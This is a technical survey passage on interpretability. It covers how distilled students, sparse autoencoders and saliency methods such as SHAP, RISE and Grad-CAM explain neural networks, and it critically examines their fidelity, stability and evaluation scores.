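Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge*, measured how much noise each region of a picture could take before the features in a layer of the student changed noticeably. If a region could take much less noise than the average background region, the layer had kept detailed information about it, and they counted the region as a visual concept.

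They compared a teacher, a student and a baseline, all VGG-16 networks. The student learned to reproduce the teacher's features at one layer, and the baseline learned from the labels alone. In the first fully connected layer, the teacher had an average of 34.0 concepts on the bird, the student had 29.6 and the baseline had 22.5. In experiments with other networks and datasets, the student usually had more concepts on the pictured object than the baseline.

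There were exceptions for mammals, where the student had slightly fewer concepts than the baseline in one layer (36.0 against 36.5) and more than the teacher in another (42.7 against 38.8). Cheng and colleagues attribute the second result to a difference in the average for background regions, which sets the threshold for a concept. The counts therefore depend partly on each network's background average.

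The results suggest that matching hidden features gives a student a richer representation of the object, but they don't show that this representation matches the teacher's. If one network keeps information only about the crest and another only about the wing, they have the same number of concepts but none in common. A layer can also keep information that the network never uses for its answer.

### Reading a medical classifier through its student

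Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Knowledge Distillation-Based Approach to Enhance Transparency of Classifier Models*, present a student's feature maps as a way to understand medical classifiers. Their teacher was DenseNet121, a network with 121 layers, and the student had five convolutional layers. For each of these layers, they averaged the maps of all N filters and laid the result over the scan:

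A(i, j) = (1/N) · Σₖ Fₖ(i, j)

The five averages are quick to compute and easy to look at. On brain scans, the fourth layer's map concentrated on regions related to the diagnosis, while the fifth covered most of the image, including the tumour.

The average doesn't distinguish evidence for a diagnosis from evidence against it. Suppose there are only two filters. One responds with a 4 at a tumour and raises the score for "tumour", while the other responds with a 4 at the edge of the skull and lowers that score. The map shows a 2 in both places. The map would also be the same whichever diagnosis we wanted to explain, since the formula doesn't include the class.

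The link from the student to the teacher is weaker still. On images of eye diseases, the teacher's accuracy was 98.4% and the best student's was 93.5%, so they must have disagreed on at least 4.9% of the test images. On brain scans and Alzheimer's scans, the accuracies were within about 1.3 percentage points, but similar accuracy doesn't mean the models make the same mistakes. Jiang and colleagues report a "fidelity score", but it compares a model's confidence before and after an adversarial change to the image, not the student's answers with the teacher's.

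It isn't even clear that the student learned from the teacher. The soft loss in the paper is

−Σ_c softmax(label_c/T) · log softmax(teacher_c/T)

This term contains no output from the student, so changing the student's weights can't change it. If the code follows the formula, the teacher has no influence on training, and the student is a small network trained only on the labels. The code may well use the usual loss instead.

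The maps directly support only statements about the student, such as "this five-layer network responds strongly near the optic disc". They can suggest that the teacher does the same, which could be tested by obscuring the optic disc and running the teacher again. Running SHAP on the student takes about 15 seconds instead of 68, but it explains a different network. If a hospital used the student itself for diagnosis, the maps would describe the model that made the decision.

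### Rudin's objection

Rudin similarly argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions from the start instead of explaining unreadable ones. She writes that an explanation that matched the original model completely would equal it, and nobody would need the original. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are can't fully trust it.

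Her second argument is a real case of the two-feature problem. COMPAS is a proprietary program used in the US justice system to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. But race is correlated with both, and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. Rudin argues that the linear model may therefore have used race to make up for a poor fit to age and criminal history. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

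The first argument needs a qualification. A student that matches the teacher on every possible input must depend on the same inputs, so a must be 2 in the table's example. But it can still use different intermediate steps, just as one program can double a number by multiplying it by 2 and another by adding it to itself. Such a student could replace the teacher, as Rudin says, even if it doesn't accurately describe the teacher's internal computation.

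Her alternative is most convincing where a readable model works as well as the original. She cites a three-rule model, based on age and the number of past crimes, that predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She also argues that image classifiers can be made partly readable without losing accuracy. But there is no comparable replacement for large language models, and Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers are still far too inefficient to serve as one.

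### Three possible replies

One reply is to claim only that a local student matches the teacher near a single input, where we can measure its fidelity and discard it if the fit is poor. This answers much of the first argument but not the second. If a decoder's variations of the cardinal picture always change the crest and the feeder together, then x₁ = x₂ throughout the neighbourhood, and the wrong student still fits perfectly.

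Another option is to train the student to match the teacher's hidden features as well as its outputs, as Zhang and colleagues did. This rules out many students, but the choice of inputs still matters. Suppose the teacher has a hidden unit h = x₁ and a score of 2h. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in all the available pictures, a student with h = x₂ and a score of 2h matches both the hidden unit and the score on those pictures.

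Matching features may not be enough even with unlimited pictures. If both models have the hidden units x₁ and x₂, their features agree on every picture, but the teacher's weights on those units can be 2 and 0 while the student's are 0 and 2. Something similar can happen in real networks. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, the layers of the ResNet-20 student and teacher had similarities of 0.89 to 0.94 on CKA, a measure that equals 1 for representations that differ only by rotation and scale. The two networks still disagreed on 23% of the test pictures.

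The third reply is to intervene on both models and compare the effects. Setting x₁ to zero reduces the teacher's score to zero but leaves the student's unchanged, which exposes the difference. The same test works on hidden units if we know which units in the two models correspond.

### Tests on language models

Two recent studies compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a student with 6 layers instead of 12. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, had both models continue sequences of numbers embedded in short sentences. They replaced the activations of one attention head or MLP at a time with averages from scrambled prompts and kept the components whose replacement reduced the model's preference for the correct number by at least 20%.

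The components Haskins and Adams kept were necessary in both models. With all components intact, the correct number's logit exceeded a wrong number's by 6.12 in the teacher and 3.75 in the student. Removing the kept components together put it about 0.3 behind in both models. But the two sets of components were organised differently. An early head in the teacher that attended to repeated elements had no counterpart in the student, which depended more heavily on fewer components. Haskins and Adams found similar changes in two other pairs of models, including one with a teacher of 8 billion parameters. The student thus learned to do the task without copying the whole mechanism. They matched heads between the models partly by judging attention patterns by eye, so they may have missed some counterparts.

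*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) used two other tasks. In one, the model has to complete a sentence with a year later than the one given, as in "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The student, DistilGPT-2, gave valid endings a total probability of 0.750, compared with 0.855 for its teacher, GPT-2. In the teacher, a head in layer 9 compares the years. A head in layer 4 of the student had very similar attention patterns, with a correlation of 0.945, and was among the components that contributed most directly to the answer. The student seems to have kept the mechanism, but in an earlier layer.

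In the other task, the model must name who received something, as in "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to". GPT-2 ranked the right name above the other in 94.8% of cases and DistilGPT-2 in only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. The teacher has heads in its later layers that pick out the right name, and none of the student's heads did this. Yet some of the student's heads had attention patterns that correlated with the teacher's at up to 0.78. Similar patterns are therefore weak evidence of a shared function, so the result for years is also less certain.

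The two models' hidden features had an average CKA of 0.92 across the matched layers, so this measure did not reveal that the student had lost an ability. Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe the loss as a complete collapse of the mechanism. The student's outputs also failed, so it wasn't giving right answers for the wrong reasons, and a fidelity test on this task alone would have caught the problem. Haskins and Adams studied the same task with the same two models and report changes similar to those for number sequences, so the severity of the loss may depend on the prompts.

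*Circuit Distillation* (2025) trains the student to match the teacher's internal components for a task as well as its outputs. According to the paper, these students use internal mechanisms aligned with their teachers' and perform better than students trained on outputs alone. The method is promising for compression, but researchers first have to know which of the teacher's components do the task and which of the student's should correspond to them. They therefore need much of the explanation of the teacher before they can train the student.

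## What can an autoencoder add to or leave out of an explanation?

An explanation that passes through an autoencoder can describe only what the code and the decoder preserve. The autoencoder may lose something the teacher uses or add something the teacher never had. It may also produce only one of many descriptions that fit equally well.

### What a low average error can hide

Suppose one layer of the bird network produces two numbers. The first, h₁, follows the brightness of the background and has a variance of 99. The second, h₂, is 1 if the bird has a crest and −1 if it doesn't. Both cases are equally common, so h₂ has a variance of 1. The teacher outputs "cardinal" whenever h₂ is positive.

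An autoencoder with room for only one number keeps h₁ and always returns the average, 0, for h₂. Its fraction of variance explained is

FVE = 1 − 1/(99 + 1) = 0.99

The teacher can no longer tell a cardinal from any other bird, even though this result looks excellent. An autoencoder that kept h₂ instead would preserve all of the teacher's answers but explain only 1% of the variance, so its reconstruction loss would be higher.

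The same thing can happen with pixels. In a greyscale picture of 224 × 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1, changing 500 crest pixels by 0.5 each adds 125 to the squared error. Brightening the whole picture by 0.05 adds about the same amount, although hardly anyone would notice the change.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a real case in language models. A few tokens produce extremely large values in a few dimensions, and these can put up to 99.9% of a layer's variance along a single direction. The unexplained share of the variance is then a very uneven average:

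unexplained = w · u₁ + (1 − w) · u₂

Here w is the dominant direction's share of the variance, u₁ is the unexplained share along that direction, and u₂ is the unexplained share everywhere else. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the sparse autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

Delisle and Tan's repair removes the dominant direction before training and adds it back, unchanged, to the reconstruction. This reduced the damage to the language model's predictions by up to 44% with the same number of active features. It leaves the dominant direction unexplained, but that direction no longer hides errors in the rest of the reconstruction.

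### How much the model's predictions suffer

A more direct measure is the model's prediction error, CE, with reconstructions inserted, as in Braun and colleagues' tests on GPT-2. *SharedSAE* (2026) defines the share of performance recovered as

recovered = (CE_average − CE_rebuilt) / (CE_average − CE_original)

CE_average is the error when the average activation replaces every activation. A score of 1 means the reconstruction leaves the error unchanged, and 0 means it is no better than the average. Other papers compare with zeros, which can make the same increase in error look smaller. For example, if the error is 3.0 originally, 3.2 with reconstructions, 7.0 with the average and 10.0 with zeros, the score is 0.95 against the average and 0.97 against zeros.

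This measure can be higher or lower than the variance explained. For Llama-3.1-8B, *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports autoencoders that explained 77.6% of the variance but recovered 98.3% of the loss. Much of the variance they missed evidently had little effect on the model's next-token predictions.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports the absolute increase in prediction error for a set of features shared between several models. The error rose by 0.04 to 0.27 across five models, so the probability of the correct next token typically fell by 4% to 24%.

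Averages over tokens can also hide rare failures. If the reconstruction makes the correct token 100 times less likely at one position in 100, and changes nothing elsewhere, the average error rises by only 0.046, even though that position may be the one that matters to an auditor looking for rare behaviour.

Reconstructions can fail badly on unfamiliar data. *Line of Sight* (2025) tested sparse autoencoders in a model that answers questions about images. Replacing the activations of the image tokens with reconstructions lowered accuracy only slightly, but when the activations of all tokens were replaced, accuracy fell almost to chance and the model stopped giving coherent answers. The paper suggests this happened because the autoencoders had trained mostly on captions, while the test used complex multiple-choice questions. Natural language autoencoders were more robust when Blasi Núñez and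 colleagues applied them to fine-tuned versions of the original models. Reconstruction became much worse only where fine-tuning had shifted the activations most.

Training the autoencoder to match the model's outputs, as Braun and colleagues did, makes it more likely to keep directions like h₂. The error terms in Ameisen and colleagues' graphs show that something is missing, but the explanation still leaves out the crest.

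### Details the decoder makes up

A decoder can also produce details that were never in the input. Suppose a VAE gives the same code to birds with and without a crest, and a certain pixel is 0.8 if there is a crest and 0.2 if there isn't. The decoder has to choose a single value v for that pixel. If both kinds of bird are equally common, the expected squared error is

½(v − 0.8)² + ½(v − 0.2)²

This is lowest at v = 0.5, which gives every bird a faint crest that no real bird has. If only 5% of the training birds have crests, the best value is 0.23, and a cardinal's crest almost disappears. In the same way, a VAE trained on birds at feeders may add traces of a feeder to a picture taken in a forest.

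Methods such as re-label distillation and ABELE explain the teacher through decoded pictures, so their students learn how the teacher responds to faint crests and added feeders. The teacher may respond differently to the original photograph.

One check is to encode and decode the photograph without any perturbation and give the result to the teacher. If the probability of "cardinal" falls from 0.94 to 0.6, the decoder has changed something the teacher uses. But an unchanged probability doesn't prove the reconstruction is accurate, because the effects of a lost crest and an added feeder could cancel out.

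### Features that absorb other features

The sparsity penalty can also distort concepts. In the earlier example with birds, taxes and poetry, it correctly favoured one feature over two, but it can also do this when two would be right. Suppose a language model represents "red" as (1, 0) and "cardinal" as (0, 1), and text about cardinals activates both, giving (1, 1). Two separate features reconstruct this with a penalty of 2φ. A single feature that points along (0.7, 0.7) reconstructs it with a penalty of about 1.4φ, so the autoencoder is pushed to merge the two concepts.

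Training therefore favours a feature for cardinals that includes their redness. The "red" feature still responds to red cars but stays inactive for cardinals. A researcher who switches off the "red" feature in a sentence about cardinals will see no change, and may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the colour.

A feature for words starting with L may be inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature, which is called absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes this example from earlier work. More training data may not reduce absorption. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent decrease in tests with up to 500 million tokens.

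A larger autoencoder may also split one feature of a smaller one into several more specific features. The number of features for birds, for example, therefore depends partly on the size of the autoencoder and isn't a count of the model's bird concepts.

### Readable features from random networks

Readable features do not prove that the teacher learned the concepts they describe. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

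For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description based on texts that activated the feature. It then used the description to judge which of the marked tokens in other texts activated the feature. The scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random networks in the largest model, but the gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

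The control suggests that random networks do so well because they still start from the same vector each time they receive a given word. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "cardinal", for example. The description "the word cardinal" is accurate for that feature, but the pattern comes from the text rather than from anything the network learned.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but in random models they didn't. Heap and colleagues therefore argue only that a high average score for readability isn't enough to show that sparse autoencoders have found what a model has learned. They don't claim that the autoencoders miss it.

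In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They froze the decoder vectors at their random starting values in one baseline and the encoder vectors in another. In a third, the decoder vectors could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values. These baselines scored close to fully trained autoencoders on readability (0.87 against 0.90), finding known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

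The third baseline is only partly random. At a cosine of 0.8, 64% of a vector's squared length is fixed and training can change the other 36%, which is enough for a cosine of about 0.6 with a direction that the model uses. The fully frozen versions are stricter controls.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check which ones the autoencoders recovered. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features for each input, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another type, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200. The data in that easier case therefore contained enough information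 to find the features, but the other methods failed to use it.

### Different runs, different features

We have no list of the correct features for a real language model, but we can at least check whether two training runs find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the features of the two runs to make each pair as similar as possible overall. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

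Autoencoders trained with different random seeds on one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their 131,000 features. Smaller autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M shared 42%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these had very accurate descriptions, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a feature can be easy to interpret and still depend on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

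Autoencoders trained separately agree on more features when they are trained on more data, but the improvement is slow. Ghosh and colleagues compared smaller training runs of one autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B with a version trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features that closely matched rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, even though the smaller runs already preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the 500-million-token version. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two such runs converge on the same features as the data grows, assuming that training finds the best solution and that all the best solutions have the same features.

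That last assumption can fail. If two features always occur together, reconstruction alone can't reliably separate them, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Delisle and Tan show that the dominant direction in language models creates another tie. Suppose the activation is (10, 0), with the dominant direction first. Both of these rebuild it perfectly:

- one feature along (1, 0), with an activation of 10
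- two features along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with an activation of 6.25

Training a TopK autoencoder doesn't favor the first solution when the autoencoder has more active features than it needs. In practice, each run used a different set of partly aligned features.

This also affects interventions. If we switch off one feature of the pair, the reconstruction becomes (5, 3.75) or (5, −3.75). It loses half of the dominant signal and gains a large sideways error, in a direction that should be zero. In four models, this sideways error alone accounted for 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing one of the 50 most important features. The features seemed important largely because removing one meant that their sideways errors no longer cancelled out. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run.

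Penalising the total activation breaks the tie, because the total is 10 for the one feature and 12.5 for the pair. On GPT-2, adding such a penalty raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction. But as with ridge regression on pixels, a penalty can make every run produce the same answer without showing that the teacher uses it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, are more optimistic about differences between runs. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. Removing features that almost always reappeared harmed reconstruction and prediction much more than removing four times as many features that almost never reappeared. The unstable features also covered similar regions of the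 activation space in every run, as two different pairs of axes can describe the same plane.

These results are compatible with those of Delisle and Tan, who also found that, across all features, important ones were slightly more likely to recur. The reversal mainly affects the highest-ranked features, which researchers are most likely to inspect. Comparing seeds is therefore most useful for the few features that an explanation names.

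### Bounds for a whole region

A single autoencoder may give different explanations for very similar inputs. Ladner and Althoff illustrate this with a request for instructions on culturing a sample with laboratory equipment. At the word "culture", four of the eight most active features in Gemma 2 2B concerned biology. After a small change to the activations, none of the four remained in the top eight. An auditor who relied on these features might then miss a dangerous request.

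Ladner and Althoff looked for such changes by collecting the activations for several paraphrases of a sentence and drawing the smallest box that contained them. They then searched the box for the point at which the top 20 features changed most. When the paraphrases differed by a single synonym, GPT-2's sparse autoencoder kept roughly 11 of its top 20 features in an average layer, and the transcoder kept about 18. On Gemma 2 2B, the autoencoder's top features changed less than the transcoder's.

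However, most points in the box don't correspond to any sentence. Two paraphrases that differ in all 768 of GPT-2's dimensions define a box with 2⁷⁶⁸ corners, and only two of those corners are real activations. The search therefore shows that the features are sensitive to small changes in the activations, but not that any paraphrase would have the same effect. Some changes in the features may also be correct, because GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next token for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases.

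The formal part of the work asks how far a replacement can stray from the original anywhere in the box H. A transcoder TC is δ-equivalent to its MLP if, in every coordinate,

|MLP(h) − TC(h)| ≤ δ for all h in H

For a sparse autoencoder, the condition is |h − SAE(h)| ≤ δ. No test set can establish this for every point in a box, because a box contains infinitely many points. Ladner and Althoff instead calculate bounds on the difference. Suppose h lies between 1 and 2, the MLP returns 2h, and the transcoder returns 2h − 1. If we bound the two outputs separately, we get 2 to 4 and 1 to 3, so the difference might be as large as 3. But both outputs depend on the same h, so the difference is always 1. The method keeps track of this shared dependence through the linear steps, and adds a margin of error wherever it approximates a nonlinear step.

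The main theorem proves that the method is sound, meaning that if it verifies a value of δ, no point in the box exceeds that value. The method may fail to verify a correct value, so Ladner and Althoff also search for points that give a lower bound on δ. The same calculation can guarantee that a feature stays in the top 20 by showing that fewer than 20 others could overtake it.

On GPT-2, both limits on δ grew in later layers, so cautious calculation alone doesn't explain the worsening. Retraining the autoencoder at layer 6 on whole boxes lowered the verified limit by about 90%, but the method could still guarantee only two or three of the top 20 features. Retraining also raised the typical limit on very small boxes (radius 0.01) from 11 to 30. It seems to have made the autoencoder less accurate near ordinary activations in exchange for smaller errors further away.

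Ladner and Althoff call a replacement with a small δ faithful, but they measure fidelity, over a region instead of a set of examples. A verified δ guarantees that the error in one layer is at most δ anywhere inside one box. The boxes are still too small to combine these guarantees across all of GPT-2's layers.

The theorem also doesn't prove that a network has, or lacks, a unique explanation. The single feature along (1, 0) and the cancelling pair each rebuild (10, 0) exactly, so δ is zero for both at that point. An autoencoder can also lose something essential while δ stays small. In the bird network, an autoencoder that keeps h₁ and always returns 0 for h₂ is never off by more than 1, but it loses the only number the teacher's answer depends on. We can detect this loss by changing h₂ inside the teacher, or by giving the teacher the reconstruction, and checking its answer.

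## How do these methods compare with LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and linear probes?

Several well-known methods also change something and check the teacher's answer, but they change the picture directly, without an autoencoder. Occlusion, the simplest, slides a grey square over the picture and records how far the teacher's probability for "cardinal" falls at each position.

Occlusion can miss parts that back each other up. Suppose the teacher gives "cardinal" a probability of 0.9 if it can see the crest, the feeder or both, and 0.1 if it sees neither. Covering only one of them changes nothing, so both get an importance of zero. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, instead averages a part's effect over every order in which one could reveal the parts. With f as the teacher's probability, the crest gets

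φ(crest) = ½ · [f(crest) − f(nothing)] + ½ · [f(both) − f(feeder)] = ½ · 0.8 + ½ · 0 = 0.4

The feeder also gets 0.4, and the two values add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. SHAP shows that both parts contribute, which is consistent with the occlusion result that no single part is necessary. Exact SHAP values for n parts require the teacher's output for all 2ⁿ combinations, so practical versions sample combinations or use gradients.

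Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide random combinations of regions. They multiply the picture x by N random masks Mᵢ and average the teacher's score over the masks that leave a given pixel visible:

S(pixel) = 1/(N · E[M]) · Σᵢ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(pixel)

E[M] is the average value of a mask. Each mask starts as a 7 × 7 grid of zeros and ones, which Petsiuk and colleagues enlarge smoothly to the size of the picture. In the example, if the masks hide each part half the time, the crest and the feeder both score 0.9, but a patch of sky that the teacher ignores still scores 0.7, so only the differences within a RISE map are informative.

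Grad-CAM uses a convolutional layer near the output instead of altered pictures. It weights each feature map Aₖ by αₖ, the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, and keeps the positive part of the sum:

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ)

This map depends on the class, unlike the plain average of feature maps that Jiang and colleagues used. The map is quick to compute but coarse, because it has only the resolution of the layer's feature maps.

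A linear probe tests whether a layer contains information about a concept that someone has named. People label examples with and without the concept, and training finds a direction w such that

p(concept) = 1/(1 + exp(−w·h))

is high for activations h from the first group and low for the others. A probe that detects crests accurately shows that the information is in the layer, but not that the teacher uses it.

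| Method | Access to the teacher | Extra training | Cost per explanation | Unit of explanation | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Outputs | None | 441 runs | Square region | Local |
| RISE | Outputs | None | 4,000 to 8,000 runs | Pixel, smoothed | Local |
| LIME | Outputs | Linear student per picture | 1,000 runs | Patch | Local |
| SHAP | Outputs, sometimes gradients | None, or a linear student per picture | 2ⁿ runs if exact, fewer with sampling | Patch, pixel or word | Local |
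| Grad-CAM | Features and gradients | None | One run forwards and backwards | Cell of a feature map | Local |
| Linear probe | Features | One classifier per concept, with labels | One run | Named concept | Global |
| Re-label distillation | Outputs | VAE, then a linear student per picture | 1,000 runs | Colour value of a pixel | Local |
| ABELE | Outputs | Autoencoder, then a tree per picture | One run per generated picture | Rule with example pictures | Local |
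| Explainer network | Features | One student per teacher | One run | Object part | Global |
| XNN | Features | One student per class or small group of classes | One run, plus a heatmap per feature | Learned concept | Global |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features | One autoencoder per layer | One run | Learned feature | Global |
| Transcoder graph | All layers | One transcoder per layer | One run, then tracing and pruning | Connection between features | Local |
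| Natural language autoencoder | Features | Two language models | About 500 tokens of text per activation | Sentence | Local |

(A run is one pass through the teacher. The figures for RISE and LIME are the settings Petsiuk and colleagues used, and 441 is the number of positions for their occlusion window, 64 pixels wide and moving 8 pixels at a time. "Global" means that one trained tool serves for every input.)

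The methods differ greatly in how much extra training they need. A probe can learn from a hundred or so labelled texts, while Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on an A100 processor to train each sparse autoencoder. For the smaller of their two language models, one training run produced 73,728 features, so the longer training is easier to justify when nobody knows in advance which concepts to look for.

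### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two ways to score saliency maps without human judgement. For the deletion score, they set pixels to a constant value, starting with the most important, and record the teacher's probability for the original class after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better. For the insertion score, they start from a blurred copy of the picture and restore the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better.

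Suppose a picture has four equal patches and the teacher relies mainly on the crest. One map ranks the crest first, and deleting patches in that order takes the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. The area under this curve is (0.45 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.21, with the two end points given half weight. Another map ranks the feeder first, which gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and an area of 0.44.

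An older measure, the pointing game, counts a map as correct if its strongest point lies inside a box that people drew around the object. If a teacher recognises cardinals by the feeder, an accurate map fails this test. The same map scores well on deletion and insertion, because they measure only the teacher's own response.

Hua and colleagues used both scores to evaluate re-label distillation, in which a linear student learns from a VAE's variations of one photograph.

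| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 | 0.7267 | 0.6663 |
| FGVis | 0.0644 | 0.0636 | – | – |
| Re-label distillation | 0.0627 | 0.0513 | 0.7190 | 0.7981 |

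(Hua and colleagues swapped the deletion scores of occlusion and Grad-CAM when they copied them. The table follows Petsiuk and colleagues' original.)

Re-label distillation has the best result in three of the four columns. In the fourth, insertion with ResNet50, it does slightly worse than RISE. Hua and colleagues write that this shortfall is on VGG16, but their table shows it on ResNet50. On deletion with ResNet50, re-label distillation has only a tiny lead over FGVis, which also produces very fine-grained maps.

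The larger leads are hard to interpret because Hua and colleagues took the scores for the first four methods from the RISE paper instead of running the methods again. Scores of this kind vary so much with the set-up that comparing them across papers can reverse the ranking. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE has a deletion score of 0.044 on ImageNet, which is less than half the figure in the table and better than re-label distillation's 0.0627. Its insertion score there is 0.50, against 0.7267 in the table.

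The VGG16 insertion score is also odd. All four methods from the RISE paper score 0.06 to 0.08 lower with VGG16 than with ResNet50, which Petsiuk and colleagues attribute to ResNet50 being the better classifier. But re-label distillation scores 0.08 higher with VGG16. Hua and colleagues don't explain this or say what kind of blank or blurred picture they started from.

Another possible reason for the low deletion scores is the maps' fine detail. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out ones on insertion. Re-label distillation has a separate weight for every colour value of every pixel, whereas RISE builds its maps from enlarged 7 × 7 grids. Deleting isolated pixels leaves a speckled picture. Petsiuk and colleagues avoided masking pixels independently because such slight changes can greatly alter a teacher's confidence. Speckles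 could therefore lower the probability of "cardinal" even if the deleted pixels included nothing the teacher normally relies on.

A random map with equally fine detail would show how much of the effect comes from speckling, but Hua and colleagues don't report one. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) does report scores for random maps. Random maps beat occlusion on insertion for three of four networks, while RISE scored about two to four times as high as the random maps.

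Both scores also depend on how the teacher responds to images unlike any photograph. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may mistake an oval region inserted on a plain background for a balloon. They reduce this problem by starting insertion from a blurred copy of the image, which they note raises the scores of all methods. Blurring doesn't work for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

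The same complaint led researchers to replace LIME's greyed-out patches with decoded pictures. RISE, LIME and occlusion all derive their maps from partly hidden pictures, so a test that hides pixels might suit them. Re-label distillation's student is never trained on such pictures, so its low deletion scores would be more impressive than theirs if someone confirmed them under identical conditions.

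*Making Sense of Dependence* and *Look at the Variance!* both consider deletion more relevant than insertion, because deletion starts from the real image and the first few steps affect the score most. However, the method proposed in *Making Sense of Dependence* does best on deletion, while RISE does best on insertion. A method that leads on only one of these scores may do so just because its maps have the right sharpness for that score.

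### Sorting gulls and cells

Qi and colleagues tested whether XNN's separate heatmaps help people more than a single one. Thirty participants sorted similar-looking pictures of either four gull species or four kinds of breast cancer cell. They sorted the pictures in batches of ten, some with no heatmap, some with one heatmap for the class score and some with XNN's seven heatmaps, one for each feature. This XNN had more than the usual five features because it covered all four classes. In a second study, 14 other people sorted pictures without heatmaps and then with a single heatmap from a different method, DeepLIFT.

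Qi and colleagues measured purity, which compares each person's groups with the network's predictions. If the network classified two pictures in a group of three as herring gulls and one as a western gull, two of the three count towards purity.

| Help given | Gulls | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 56% | 75% |
| One heatmap, DeepLIFT | 57.8% | 69.2% |
| One heatmap, ExcitationBP | 62% | 69.6% |
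| XNN's seven heatmaps | 72% | 79% |

XNN's advantage over a single heatmap was statistically significant for both gulls and cells. For cells, its four-point gain over no heatmap was not significant, and a single heatmap seemed to make people perform slightly worse.

Even random sorting gets a high purity score in such small batches. Someone who sorted ten pictures at random into four groups of two or three would score about 54% to 59%, depending on how many of each kind the batch contained. The 56% for gulls is therefore about what guessing would give, and XNN raised people from guessing to a moderate level of skill. With cells, people could already see useful differences themselves, so an explanation could help them less.

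The study is still some of the best evidence that several learned concepts explain more to people than one map. But the interface also showed each feature's contribution as a number above its heatmap. Two gulls with similar numbers probably belong to the same category, so participants could have matched the numbers without learning what the features represent. Showing the numbers without the heatmaps would separate the effect of the numbers from that of the heatmaps.

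Participants' opinions poorly reflected their results. They rated XNN's help significantly higher overall, but when sorting gulls, they were about as confident with one heatmap as with seven, even though they scored ten points higher with seven.

### Does the map depend on the teacher?

People may also find a map convincing when it has little to do with the network. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards. A map that explains what the network has learned should change as a result. Grad-CAM's maps and plain gradient maps did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed when the upper layers became random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector.

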